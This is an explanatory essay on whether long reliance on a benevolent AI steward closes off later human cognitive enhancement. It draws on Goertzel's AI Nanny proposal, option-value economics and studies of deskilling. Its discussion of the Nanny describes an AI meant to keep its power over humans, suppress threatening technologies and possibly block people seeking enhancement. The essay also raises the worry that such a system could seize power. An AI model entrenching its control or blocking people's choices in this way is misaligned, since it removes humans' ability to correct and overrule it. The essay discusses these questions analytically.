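# Whether Long Reliance on AI Stewards Closes Off Later Human Cognitive Parity

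## What does it mean to postpone human cognitive parity under an AI steward?

An AI steward is an AI system that makes or carries out most important decisions on people's behalf. It might run the economy, keep the peace, direct medical research and settle questions that parliaments and companies settle today. No such system exists, but researchers and philosophers discuss it as one way people could live alongside machines more intelligent than themselves. The benevolent steward discussed here reliably tries to do what is good for people and has the competence to do it.

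People in its care would still be weaker thinkers than the system caring for them. Cognitive enhancement could change that. The term covers any lasting increase in a person's own mental abilities beyond the present human range, by biological or technical means. A cup of coffee does not qualify, because its effect wears off, and neither does a chatbot, because the ability stays in the machine. The main routes are these:

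- Embryo selection and gene editing: parents choose among embryos by their genes, or doctors alter the genes, so that the children have greater abilities.
- Brain-computer interfaces: electronic devices pass signals directly between a brain and a computer.
- Whole brain emulation: a computer runs a detailed model of a particular brain, so that the model thinks as that brain would.

The routes differ in speed and in how far they could go. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers thought that humans who wanted to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems would probably have to give up their biological core entirely, either by gradually replacing parts of the brain or by scanning it and loading the result into a computer. If he is right, better genes and implants are at most intermediate steps.

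Cognitive parity is the state in which humans, probably enhanced ones, can think as well as the most capable AI systems. Delay is the policy of living under an AI steward now and postponing enhancement toward parity until it is safer. This differs from a pause in AI development because the advanced AI already exists and human enhancement is what gets postponed. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal for such a pause by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, which would put off superintelligence until 2040 so that the world has time to prepare.

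Other writers would reverse the order and make humans smarter first. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how smarter humans might then solve the problem of giving AI systems safe goals. The reasoning is that the smartest humans share the basic prosocial motives of everyone else, whereas an AI might not. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, have in mind a team of genetically engineered geniuses who would help the planet through the transition.

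Chalmers saw four possible outcomes for humans in a world with AI far beyond the human level: extinction, isolation from the AI systems, life among them as inferiors, or integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves. Living under an AI steward is a kind of inferiority. Chalmers allowed that inferiority might be more attractive if the AI systems valued human happiness above everything else, but he much preferred a world of peers, because inferiority could deprive human lives of significance. He presented the four outcomes as alternatives, but postponing parity makes two of them successive stages, inferiority now and integration later, so it depends on people still being able to move from the first to the second.

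### Three readings of parity

To match an AI "in thinking" can mean at least three things, and a society could have one without the others.

Individual parity, the most demanding kind, means that a single person can solve hard problems as well as the best AI system. No unenhanced human could do this under a steward far above the human level, so individual parity lies entirely in the future and depends on enhancement.

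Supervisory parity is a weaker standard. It requires only that people can understand the steward's decisions and catch the bad ones, even if they could never have come up with the good ones. Checking a solution is often easier than finding it, as when a mathematician verifies a proof that she would never have discovered. But a plan that unfolds over decades may be sound for reasons that only a stronger mind can follow. Some safety proposals depend on supervisory parity without naming it. What Chalmers called a "cautious intelligence explosion", for example, requires someone who can study the first AI systems. Designers give those systems a strong aversion to creating successors, study them, and only then decide whether to go on to the next generation.

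Collective parity compares the AI with humanity as a whole, including its institutions and division of labour. Salamon and Bostrom (2011) made this kind of comparison in *The Intelligence Explosion* when they described AI systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". A civilisation could in principle keep pace with a machine that outthinks each of its members, much as an aircraft company builds airliners that none of its engineers could build alone.

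This difference affects what people could lose. Humans today have at least some supervisory and collective parity with their machines, but both kinds depend on trained judgement and working institutions, which can decay. Nobody has yet reached individual parity, so people could lose only the way to reach it.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The most detailed proposal for delay is *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He wanted to hold off the Singularity, the point at which AI improves itself far beyond human intelligence, until people understood how to bring it about well. To do this, he proposed an artificial general intelligence that was only mildly superhuman, perhaps "as far above humans as humans are above apes". It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a very large force of robots.

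The design relies mainly on the Nanny's preprogrammed goals. It would have strong inhibitions against modifying those goals, against rapidly changing its own general intelligence, and against any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would have a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its other goals, and it would stay open to thoughtful people who suggested that it was misreading its instructions. It would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

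Although Goertzel framed the proposal as a delay of the Singularity, it would delay parity as well. Responding to a worry that the Nanny would seize power, he wrote that it would be smarter and more powerful than any human, and that its goals would include staying that way for the 200 years. A human who caught up with it would defeat that goal. The delay would also be enforced, whereas people who merely chose to forgo enhancement could change their minds at any time.

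The security argument for delay, which Goertzel made for his AI Nanny, is that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage while people become less able to monitor it. Enhancing human intelligence could add to the danger, since a person able to match the steward might also be able to evade it. It therefore seems safer to wait until someone knows how to raise human intelligence without making reckless people more dangerous.

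Goertzel chose the name "AI Nanny" deliberately, because a nanny watches over children until they grow up and then leaves, and the AI would likewise protect humanity while it grew up collectively. The comparison assumes that people mature while someone looks after them. Children do, because their brains develop on a biological schedule and a decent nanny makes them do things for themselves, but adults under a steward have no such schedule. In Goertzel's account, humanity matures by gaining knowledge. He expected that after two centuries of protected research, people would have a much better idea of what is possible. That holds if people do the research or at least absorb it. If AI systems do the research and people don't absorb it, the knowledge will exist but people won't have matured.

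Little in the Nanny's design would help people reach cognitive parity. Its robots include "teacher robots", but none of its mandates requires it to educate people or raise their abilities. Chalmers, by contrast, mentioned AI systems designed to value human enhancement. The handover clause also fits the nursery analogy poorly, because control passes to a more intelligent AI and not to the grown children. To explain how the Nanny would spot a dangerous invention, Goertzel compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees, which do not grow up to match their supervisor's intelligence.

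When asked what happens after the 200 years are over, he answered, "I have no effing idea, and that's the whole point". But he wanted there to be many copies of himself, some staying roughly as he was but immortal, and others gradually fusing with vastly more powerful AI minds. He wanted everyone else to have the same choice, with room for people who preferred to stay unenhanced. So he hoped for parity, or something beyond it, after the delay, though no part of the mechanism produces it. If the hard problems remained unsolved, he suggested launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. If they were solved after 20 years, people would have to wait the other 180, but he didn't think this would be a great hardship, since they would be alive and enjoying themselves. He replied only "Oops" to the objection that someone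 might discover a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it could no longer be undone.

People could keep renewing a delay indefinitely. In the abstract of his 2012 journal paper, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel allowed for a Nanny built to forestall the Singularity "eternally" as well as one built to postpone it. In his 2011 essay, he had rejected permanent or very long constraints on new technology as undesirable and admitted that the figure of 200 years was somewhat arbitrary.

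Critics have doubted that anyone could build a safe Nanny. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued, according to a summary on LessWrong, that it would require solving most of the problems of building a fully friendly AI, in which case there is less to gain by building the Nanny first. Goertzel thought the Nanny would be much easier to build, but his emphasis has since shifted. In a 2026 debate with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said that he would speed up AI development if he could, and that a benevolent world government setting the pace was a pleasant idea but not where geopolitics was heading. He also doubted that anyone could keep a super AI confined to pure optimization from growing, and the Nanny's inhibition against rapid self-modification is a similar constraint. The Nanny is therefore more useful as a worked example of delay than as a guide to what Goertzel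 now recommends.

### The foreclosure argument

Delay seems cautious because it appears to leave people free to enhance themselves later. Foreclosure is the loss of that choice, whether because enhancement has become impossible, because it would require too great a sacrifice, or because nobody remains who is able or willing to choose it. The argument that delay leads to foreclosure starts from the assumption that the steward is benevolent.

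1. *Skills.* Under a steward people practise delegation, handing tasks to the AI instead of doing them. Deskilling follows: they lose abilities, or never acquire them, because the AI exercises those abilities in their place.
2. *Institutions.* The universities, laboratories, regulators and elected bodies that could develop enhancement and decide about it wither or become ceremonial, because the steward does their work better.
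3. *Motivation.* People who are safe and comfortable, and who remember no other life, come to want parity less.
4. *Capability gap.* AI systems go on improving while unenhanced humans stay roughly where they are, so that enhancement has further to go with every year of waiting.
5. *No reliable repair.* Neither the people nor the steward will make good these losses when the time comes to choose.

Therefore, after a long enough delay, humans no longer have the choice of parity that they had at the start.

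All five premises are empirical, and someone could accept two or three of them and reject the rest. The effects they describe also reinforce one another. Having fewer trained neuroscientists weakens laboratories, which then attract fewer students, so fewer neuroscientists are trained later. This is path dependence, in which earlier steps change which later outcomes people can reach, or how hard they are to reach.

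The premises apply more strongly to some stewards than to others. The capability-gap premise is weaker for the Nanny than for a steward free to improve itself, because the Nanny's intelligence would stay nearly fixed for two centuries and humans could more easily catch up, if it let them. But the gap would open again at the handover, when a more intelligent AI takes control. The motivation premise is weaker if the steward succeeds in abolishing involuntary death, since many of the people deciding in year 200 would then remember year one. This premise resembles an idea Goertzel took from Chalmers, that if the Singularity fails to arrive in the next few centuries, the most likely cause is a "motivational defeater", meaning that humanity or human-level AI gives up the effort. People could likewise stop pursuing enhancement even if they had the technology for it.

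A defender of delay should challenge the fifth premise most strongly. A system competent enough to run the world could presumably also teach, rebuild a laboratory or enhance a brain, and people would not need to understand the enhancement to receive it. Whether the system would help depends on its goals. Suppose a minority want to enhance themselves in the Nanny's 150th year. No mandate requires the Nanny to help them, and its duty to suppress threatening technologies might well require it to stop them.

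Even a sound argument from these premises could end in any of three conclusions, which differ a good deal in strength.

**Parity becomes impossible** when nothing humans can do would lead to it any more. Lost skills alone would hardly make it impossible, since children would still be born with ordinary human brains and a capable steward could still teach them. It would take a stronger barrier, such as a steward that nobody can overrule and whose fixed goals rule out parity. That barrier would be political, because it concerns who holds control, even if everyone had consented to it.

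**Parity becomes harder to achieve.** This is the easiest conclusion to support and the easiest for a defender of delay to accept. Bostrom compared deciding when to launch superintelligence to the decision of a patient who puts off risky surgery in the hope of a safer method, while the disease continues to threaten his life. A steward that cures diseases removes most of that danger. The foreclosure argument adds another danger, that the patient becomes less fit for surgery as he waits. But the surgery may improve faster than the patient declines. Greater difficulty forecloses parity only when nobody can overcome it. Until then, delay keeps some option value, which is the extra worth of leaving a later and better-informed choice open.

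**Parity becomes pointless.** Humans could still reach it, but it would no longer bring them what had made it worth wanting. Goertzel reported a stronger view from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who held that the human part of any merged mind would soon be irrelevant, because the computing power physically possible in a grain of sand exceeds that of the whole human race by many orders of magnitude. If he is right, delay is not the cause, because enhancement begun today would end the same way. Delay would be the cause only if parity were worth much less late than early, perhaps because the steward had by then made the decisions in which people wanted an equal part.

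## When does waiting really keep a choice open?

Since the 1970s, economists have studied when delay has option value, mostly in connection with land and pollution. They found that waiting is valuable only if people learn something useful in the meantime and can still act on it.

### The value of an open choice

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a project whenever its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year showed that this rule can go wrong when the project is irreversible and better information will arrive later. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) set out the argument in its most basic form.

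Suppose someone owns a piece of land and can develop it now, develop it later or leave it wild. Development is permanent. The owner doesn't yet know whether the land will be worth more wild or developed, but she will find out before the later decision. Call the future value of the wild land W and that of the developed land D. If she waits and then picks the better use, she can expect E[max(W, D)], where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. If she picks a use in advance, she can expect only max(E[W], E[D]), the better of the two averages. The difference is the option value:

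option value = E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

The value of the option to wait is never negative, because someone who decides after seeing the facts can still make the choice she would have made without them. Suppose, for example, that wild land will certainly be worth 60, while developed land is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. Choosing in advance yields at most 60 on average and waiting yields 80, so the option is worth 20.

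Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. In their example, a firm is deciding whether to build a factory, knowing it could never recover the money. The price of the factory's product will either rise or fall next year and then stay where it is. If the firm waits a year, it can decide once it knows the price. Dixit and Pindyck compared the firm's opportunity to invest to a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. As Fisher pointed out, the firm gains only because it can both postpone the decision and learn by waiting.

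*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) explains why the two theories measure different things, although Fisher had concluded that they measure the same thing. Arrow and Fisher measure what learning adds for someone who will wait anyway. Dixit and Pindyck measure what waiting adds overall, after subtracting what the person could have had by deciding now or never. So people who wait may learn a great deal and still end up worse off than if they had acted at once. Showing that people will know more about enhancement in a century therefore shows that delay has a benefit, but not that the benefit is large enough to justify waiting.

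It is also unclear how much people would learn about enhancement while they postponed it. The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis treats the opportunity to learn as a separate condition, which uncertainty and irreversibility do not guarantee. A steward could study brains and run simulations, but people may discover some facts only when somebody tries enhancement, such as whether people with greatly increased intelligence keep their values. If the steward prevents every attempt, people may never get that evidence.

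### When waiting is irreversible too

In Fisher's example, the wild land is still there when the owner returns. People who postpone enhancement can't count on this, because the option may decay while they wait. Climate economists have dealt with a similar problem, since both cutting emissions and not cutting them commit society to things it cannot undo.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998) describes two irreversibilities that work in opposite directions. A power company that installs equipment to clean its exhaust gases cannot get the money back, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years and damaged ecosystems may never recover, which is a reason to act early. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad 1996) analyses the tension between the two. In an earlier Kolstad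 model that Pindyck summarises, faster learning calls for lower emissions today if the policy has no sunk costs. If part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty can call for either higher or lower emissions today.

The sunk cost of acting can justify a long wait. In one of Pindyck's models, the harm done by each unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time, and society can never recover what it spends on stopping emissions. Society should wait until the harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the ordinary cost-benefit threshold, where γ is above 1 and falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4%, no upward trend and a yearly volatility of 20%, γ is 2, so the harm has to reach twice the ordinary threshold.

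In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that the standard theorem does not support some economists' argument that the prospect of better information is a reason to cut emissions more now. Even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of the theorem's sufficient conditions. In a working-paper version, Ulph and Ulph also adapted an empirical climate model and found that for most parameter values the prospect of learning was a reason for smaller cuts now.

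With enhancement, too, both acting early and waiting can cause losses that people cannot recover. Nobody can easily undo an uploaded mind or an edited genome, and skills and institutions may decay if people wait under a steward. The advice to keep one's options open therefore favors neither choice until someone has estimated both losses, though it may favor a middle course. Pindyck noted that governments can begin with policies of limited scope. A society under a steward could likewise test removable implants on a few volunteers and continue training neuroscientists. These steps would be easier to reverse than full enhancement and would slow the losses that come with waiting.

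### An illustrative calculation

A small example shows how the two risks trade off. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that enhancing now is worth 100 if it goes well, which has probability p, and −200 if it goes badly. Its expected value is 100p − 200(1 − p), which equals 300p − 200. Waiting reveals which case holds. If enhancement would go well, people then choose it and gain 100. If it would go badly, they stay under the steward for good, which counts as 0. But the choice survives the wait only with probability s, and people who lose it also end up at 0. Waiting is therefore worth 100ps, and it beats enhancing now when

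s > (300p − 200) / (100p)

If p is below two thirds, enhancing now does more harm than good on average, so waiting is better even if the choice will probably disappear. Above two thirds, the required s rises from 0.14 at p = 0.7 to 0.89 at p = 0.95.

If people have a 1% chance each year of losing the choice, the probability s that they still have it is about 0.74 after 30 years and 0.13 after 200 years, the term Goertzel gave his AI Nanny.

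| Chance that enhancement goes well (p) | Value of enhancing now | Value of waiting 30 years | Value of waiting 200 years | Wait at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −20 | 44 | 8 | none: waiting always wins |
| 0.7 | 10 | 52 | 9 | 194 years |
| 0.8 | 40 | 59 | 11 | 69 years |
| 0.9 | 70 | 67 | 12 | 25 years |
| 0.95 | 85 | 70 | 13 | 11 years |

At p = 0.7, a 30-year wait is worth five times as much as enhancing now, while a 200-year wait is worth slightly less than enhancing now. At p = 0.95, even 30 years is too long. Traeger's distinction matters in that case because the information is worth about 7 to people who wait 30 years, yet they end up about 15 worse off than if they had acted at once.

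A fixed term reduces the value of waiting if people learn early whether enhancement is safe. At p = 0.7, waiting would be worth 57 if they learned this after 20 years and could act on it then, but 9 if they had to wait the full 200 years.

These figures hold only if waiting always reveals the answer. At p = 0.7, waiting 30 years without learning anything would be worth 7, compared with 10 for enhancing now. But a 6% chance of learning the answer would be enough to make waiting the better choice. At p = 0.8, it would take a 35% chance.

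The value of zero for permanent stewardship reflects a judgement about how good that life is, so people who agree about every risk can still disagree about delay. Someone who expects to be happy under the steward might set it at 50, which makes a 30-year wait at p = 0.95 slightly better than enhancing now if the other two values are unchanged. Someone who shares Chalmers's dislike of inferiority might set it at −50, which reduces the longest worthwhile wait at p = 0.7 from 194 years to 56.

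The example also leaves out discounting, so 100 in two centuries counts as much as 100 today. With a discount rate of 3% a year, that future 100 would count for about 0.3, and the longest worthwhile wait at p = 0.7 would be 49 years. Many philosophers reject discounting the welfare of future people merely because they live later. Even without discounting, people who reach parity 30 years late miss 30 years of it, a loss the example ignores. The loss is small if parity lasts for millions of years, but large for someone with 40 years to live.

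A steady yearly chance of losing the choice has much the same effect as a discount rate. Pindyck reports the same effect in a climate model by Narain and Fisher, in which a catastrophe may occur at any time and permanently reduce welfare to zero.

### How the risk changes over time

Path dependence makes it unlikely that the chance of losing the choice would stay at 1% every year. The economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known accounts of it in the 1980s. In David's example, typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had it, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, so it persisted whether or not it was the best one. Arthur showed more generally that when each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next, small early events can decide which competing technology takes over the market.

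If the losses under a steward feed on one another, the danger starts small and grows. Suppose the yearly chance of losing the choice is 0.01% in the first year and rises by 0.01 percentage points every year, reaching 2% in year 200. The probability that the choice survives 200 years is still about 0.13, but the probability that it survives 30 years rises from 0.74 to 0.95, and a 30-year wait now beats enhancing even at p = 0.95. Self-reinforcing losses are therefore a much stronger argument against long delays than against short ones, provided that people stop waiting in time.

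The risk may instead come at the start, as with Arthur's small early events. The goals that designers first give the steward may permanently determine whether parity is possible. If there were an even chance that those goals ruled out parity forever, and no risk afterwards, s would be 0.5 after both one year and 200 years. Shortening the delay would then achieve nothing, and people who cared about parity would have to act before the steward took over.

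### What people can leave to the steward

One reason to leave the problem to the steward is that a superintelligent and aligned system, meaning one that reliably tries to do what people want, could presumably work out how to enhance them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this reasoning for many of the challenges that rapid AI progress would bring. They see little point, for example, in searching for drug candidates by hand if AI will soon do it far better. They reject it when a challenge arrives before AI can handle it, or when an opportunity to deal with the challenge closes early. They also favour early work that affects who will have superintelligent help, how soon, and what kind of advice it gives.

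MacAskill and Moorhouse's criteria separate the science of enhancement from its rules fairly clearly, though they were not writing about enhancement. The science resembles drug discovery, so people lose little by leaving most of it until a steward can help, and the technology might be better by then. People could lose more by delaying the rules because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, norms set early can last. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A right to seek enhancement would need to be among the steward's goals before the steward took power, especially if it had Goertzel's strong inhibition against modifying those goals.

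Training also takes time, and AI may not shorten it much. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention training as one of the time lags that call for an early start, because people who remain in control will rely on what they already know when events speed up. Someone who has to judge whether an enhancement is safe needs years of education, and so do her teachers. A society that waited until the decision was due would have to find these people at once or rely on the steward's judgment of whether the enhancement was safe.

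Decisions about how to share power are the hardest to postpone. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out on top. Before a race to superintelligence, two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one had won, it would no longer have a reason to share. Similarly, people who don't yet know who will control the steward could all agree to equal access to enhancement, but those who later controlled it might prefer to keep everyone else unenhanced. If the steward obeyed them, the others could not get it to restore the balance of power. A benevolent steward would not obey them, so this danger depends on how its benevolence is secured.

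MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a delay they might support. Countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for a time, so that society could use superintelligence to work out how to govern space. A moratorium on enhancement could have the same purpose. But postponing enhancement may make people less able to decide about it, whereas they don't become less able to settle the stars by waiting.

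### Whose choice is it?

Humanity may keep a choice that many individuals lose by dying during the wait. Bostrom makes this point about the launch of superintelligence, in an analysis that counts only the interests of people who already exist. The old and the sick are less able to wait for better odds, so their interests favour an earlier launch than those of the young and healthy do. He adds that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off will probably favour an earlier date too.

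The same conflict appears in the illustrative calculation if each person multiplies the chance that the choice stays open by her own chance of living that long. Suppose p = 0.8, so waiting is better if s is above 0.5, and the wait is 30 years with a 1% yearly risk of losing the choice. According to Bostrom, healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries have a yearly chance of dying of about 0.05 to 0.08%. If that rate stayed constant, such a person would have a 0.72 chance of still having the choice after 30 years, so she should wait. Someone with a 3% yearly chance of dying would have only a 0.30 chance and should enhance now, even though the two people agree on all the facts about enhancement.

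Bostrom's argument is weaker against delaying enhancement than against delaying superintelligence, because a benevolent steward would already provide the medicine that people in his scenario die waiting for. Hardly anyone would die before they could choose enhancement if the steward abolished involuntary death within a few years, but most people who were old at the start would if it took 50 years.

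People who give equal weight to future generations may be less troubled by these deaths, since the choice passes to others. But those others would have had no say in the delay, and they would inherit whatever chance of parity was left. Letting people who cannot wait volunteer for early enhancement could ease the conflict. Their experience would also give everyone else the information that makes waiting worthwhile. The main obstacle is the security argument for delay, which applies even to a few volunteers.

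## Do people lose abilities that AI exercises for them?

The foreclosure argument begins with lost skills. Nobody has lived under a steward, but researchers have measured what people can do on their own after working with today's AI tools. People can end up without an ability in three ways, which writers often lump together as deskilling:

- Decay: a person has a skill, stops using it and gets worse at it.
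- Failure to acquire: a person never learns the skill, because the tool did the work that would have taught it. Ke and colleagues, writing about medical education in 2026, call this "never-skilling".
- Giving up: a person could do the task, or could work out how, but stops trying sooner than she would have without the tool.

Skills can decay only in people who learned them before the steward took over. Their grandchildren would never have learned those skills, so over a delay of several generations, failure to acquire skills matters far more than decay. Giving up could do harm at any time, because learning anything difficult takes persistence.

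### Doing worse without the tool

People who perform worse when someone takes their tool away have not necessarily suffered any of these losses. A cyclist who has to walk covers less ground, but cycling has not weakened her legs. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, warn against reading such a drop as damage. They propose comparing a person's state after one history of AI use with the state she would have reached after another. Applied to skill, the comparison is:

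residual effect = unaided ability after using AI − unaided ability after the alternative history

The alternative might be practice without AI or with an AI that gives only hints. Nobody can observe the same person after both histories, so researchers have to compare groups, preferably ones formed at random. The gap between one person's performance with and without AI is a different quantity, and it can be very large even when the residual effect is zero.

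### Pupils who never learn the skill

A school mathematics experiment shows how far apart the two quantities can be. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports on nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. Some classes practised with an open chatbot that answered questions, others with a tutor version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and the rest without AI. Minutes later, all the pupils took an exam without AI, on problems matching those they had practised.

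During practice, pupils with the open chatbot solved 48% more problems than pupils without AI, and pupils with the tutor solved 127% more, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reported. On the exam, the open-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, while the tutor group did about as well. These percentages, combined with the effects that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues give in points, imply roughly the following average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

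| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Open chatbot | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Tutor | 0.65 | 0.31 |

Pupils given the AI tutor did about twice as well when they could use it as when they couldn't. Without it, they did as well as pupils who had never used AI, so the drop alone doesn't show that the tutor harmed them. But they seem to have learned little or nothing from the additional problems they solved.

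The 17% loss for the open chatbot is uncertain. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the published data and obtained the same estimate, an exam score 0.054 lower. But the experimenters had assigned whole classrooms to each version, and pupils in one classroom share a teacher and influence one another. The precision therefore depends heavily on the number of classrooms, and the analysis had only 44. After corrections suited to so few classrooms, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from a loss of 0.124 to a gain of 0.015. Without adjusting for differences between teachers, the estimated loss also shrinks to 0.020. A loss is still the best guess, but the experiment cannot rule out that there was none.

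The exam came within minutes of the practice session, so it measured how much pupils had learned from that session. It could hardly detect the decay of an older skill, and it did not show how much pupils remembered a month later. Some of these losses may persist, because Liu and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates did lastingly worse after AI-assisted coursework.

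Other learners have kept their gains from AI help when they worked alone. Lira and colleagues (2025), whom Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite, found that people wrote better without help after practising with AI. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants. People who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who got no help. The ChatGPT gains did not differ significantly from those of people who received help written by human tutors. So AI can either teach a skill or replace it, and a benevolent steward could presumably choose to teach. The tutor in the Turkish school was a simple attempt at this. It avoided the harm, if there was any, but did no better than ordinary practice.

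People can also learn an AI's mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Vicente and colleagues (2025) in which 86 medical students practised a simulated diagnosis. Some received advice from an AI that was right about most cases but consistently wrong about one type. When those students later worked alone, they got 26% of that type wrong, compared with 1% among students who had practised without AI. They did slightly better than the other students on the remaining cases.

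This is a serious problem for supervisory parity, the ability to understand a steward's decisions and catch the bad ones. The students had learned the same wrong rule the machine used, whereas students who had failed to learn the diagnosis might have known they needed to check. A supervisor who makes the same mistakes as the steward will approve them, however well she has kept up her skills.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026) reports an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on how programmers form skills. It belongs with the studies of skill acquisition. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, list it among studies limited to small samples.

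### Doctors on days without AI

The strongest evidence for decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the colon with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such systems raised the share of exams that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

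Four Polish centres introduced one of these systems in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

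The later patients also differed from the earlier ones. More were men, who have adenomas more often, but their median age was 59 rather than 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower for the later patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

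The study had no comparison centres that went without AI throughout, so other changes at the four centres that winter could have contributed to the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Sánchez's review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), classes the finding as a "signal", his term for results from a single study or from a design open to other explanations. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two of his coauthors described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

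A later Norwegian trial tested for the same effect and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

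| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. Afterwards, their detection rate was lower than with AI but higher than at the start, mostly because some of the doctors who found the fewest polyps did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. If each doctor had returned to her original rate, the group's rate would still have been 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases, and so neither learning nor deskilling. Three of the six experienced doctors ended with a higher rate than they started with, and the other three with a lower one.

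The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian study had only six experienced doctors, and its confidence interval for them includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result. These doctors also did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

Another difference is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once the AI is gone. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, which both teams cite, doctors who had the AI switched on moved their eyes over a shorter distance, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. If doctors carried this habit over to days without AI, they would miss adenomas that they still knew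 how to recognise. That seems a more likely explanation for the decline than losing the knowledge within three months, after 27 years of practice.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in one of the letters about the Polish study, argue that doctors redirect their attention when a tool reliably takes over part of a task. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame for polyps may spend more on exposing the whole surface of the colon or on deciding which growths matter. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the system off. A society under a steward could do the same, provided that it still saw a reason to.

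### People who stop trying

Liu and colleagues measured whether people kept trying, as well as what they were able to do. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In every experiment, one group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model had already been given the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?" A control group worked without AI throughout. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, wrong answers carried no penalty, and pay did not depend on the score.

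The table gives the results for the last three problems, with the AI group first and the control group second. The last column is the share of problems solved divided by the share attempted.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved | Skipped | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
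| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

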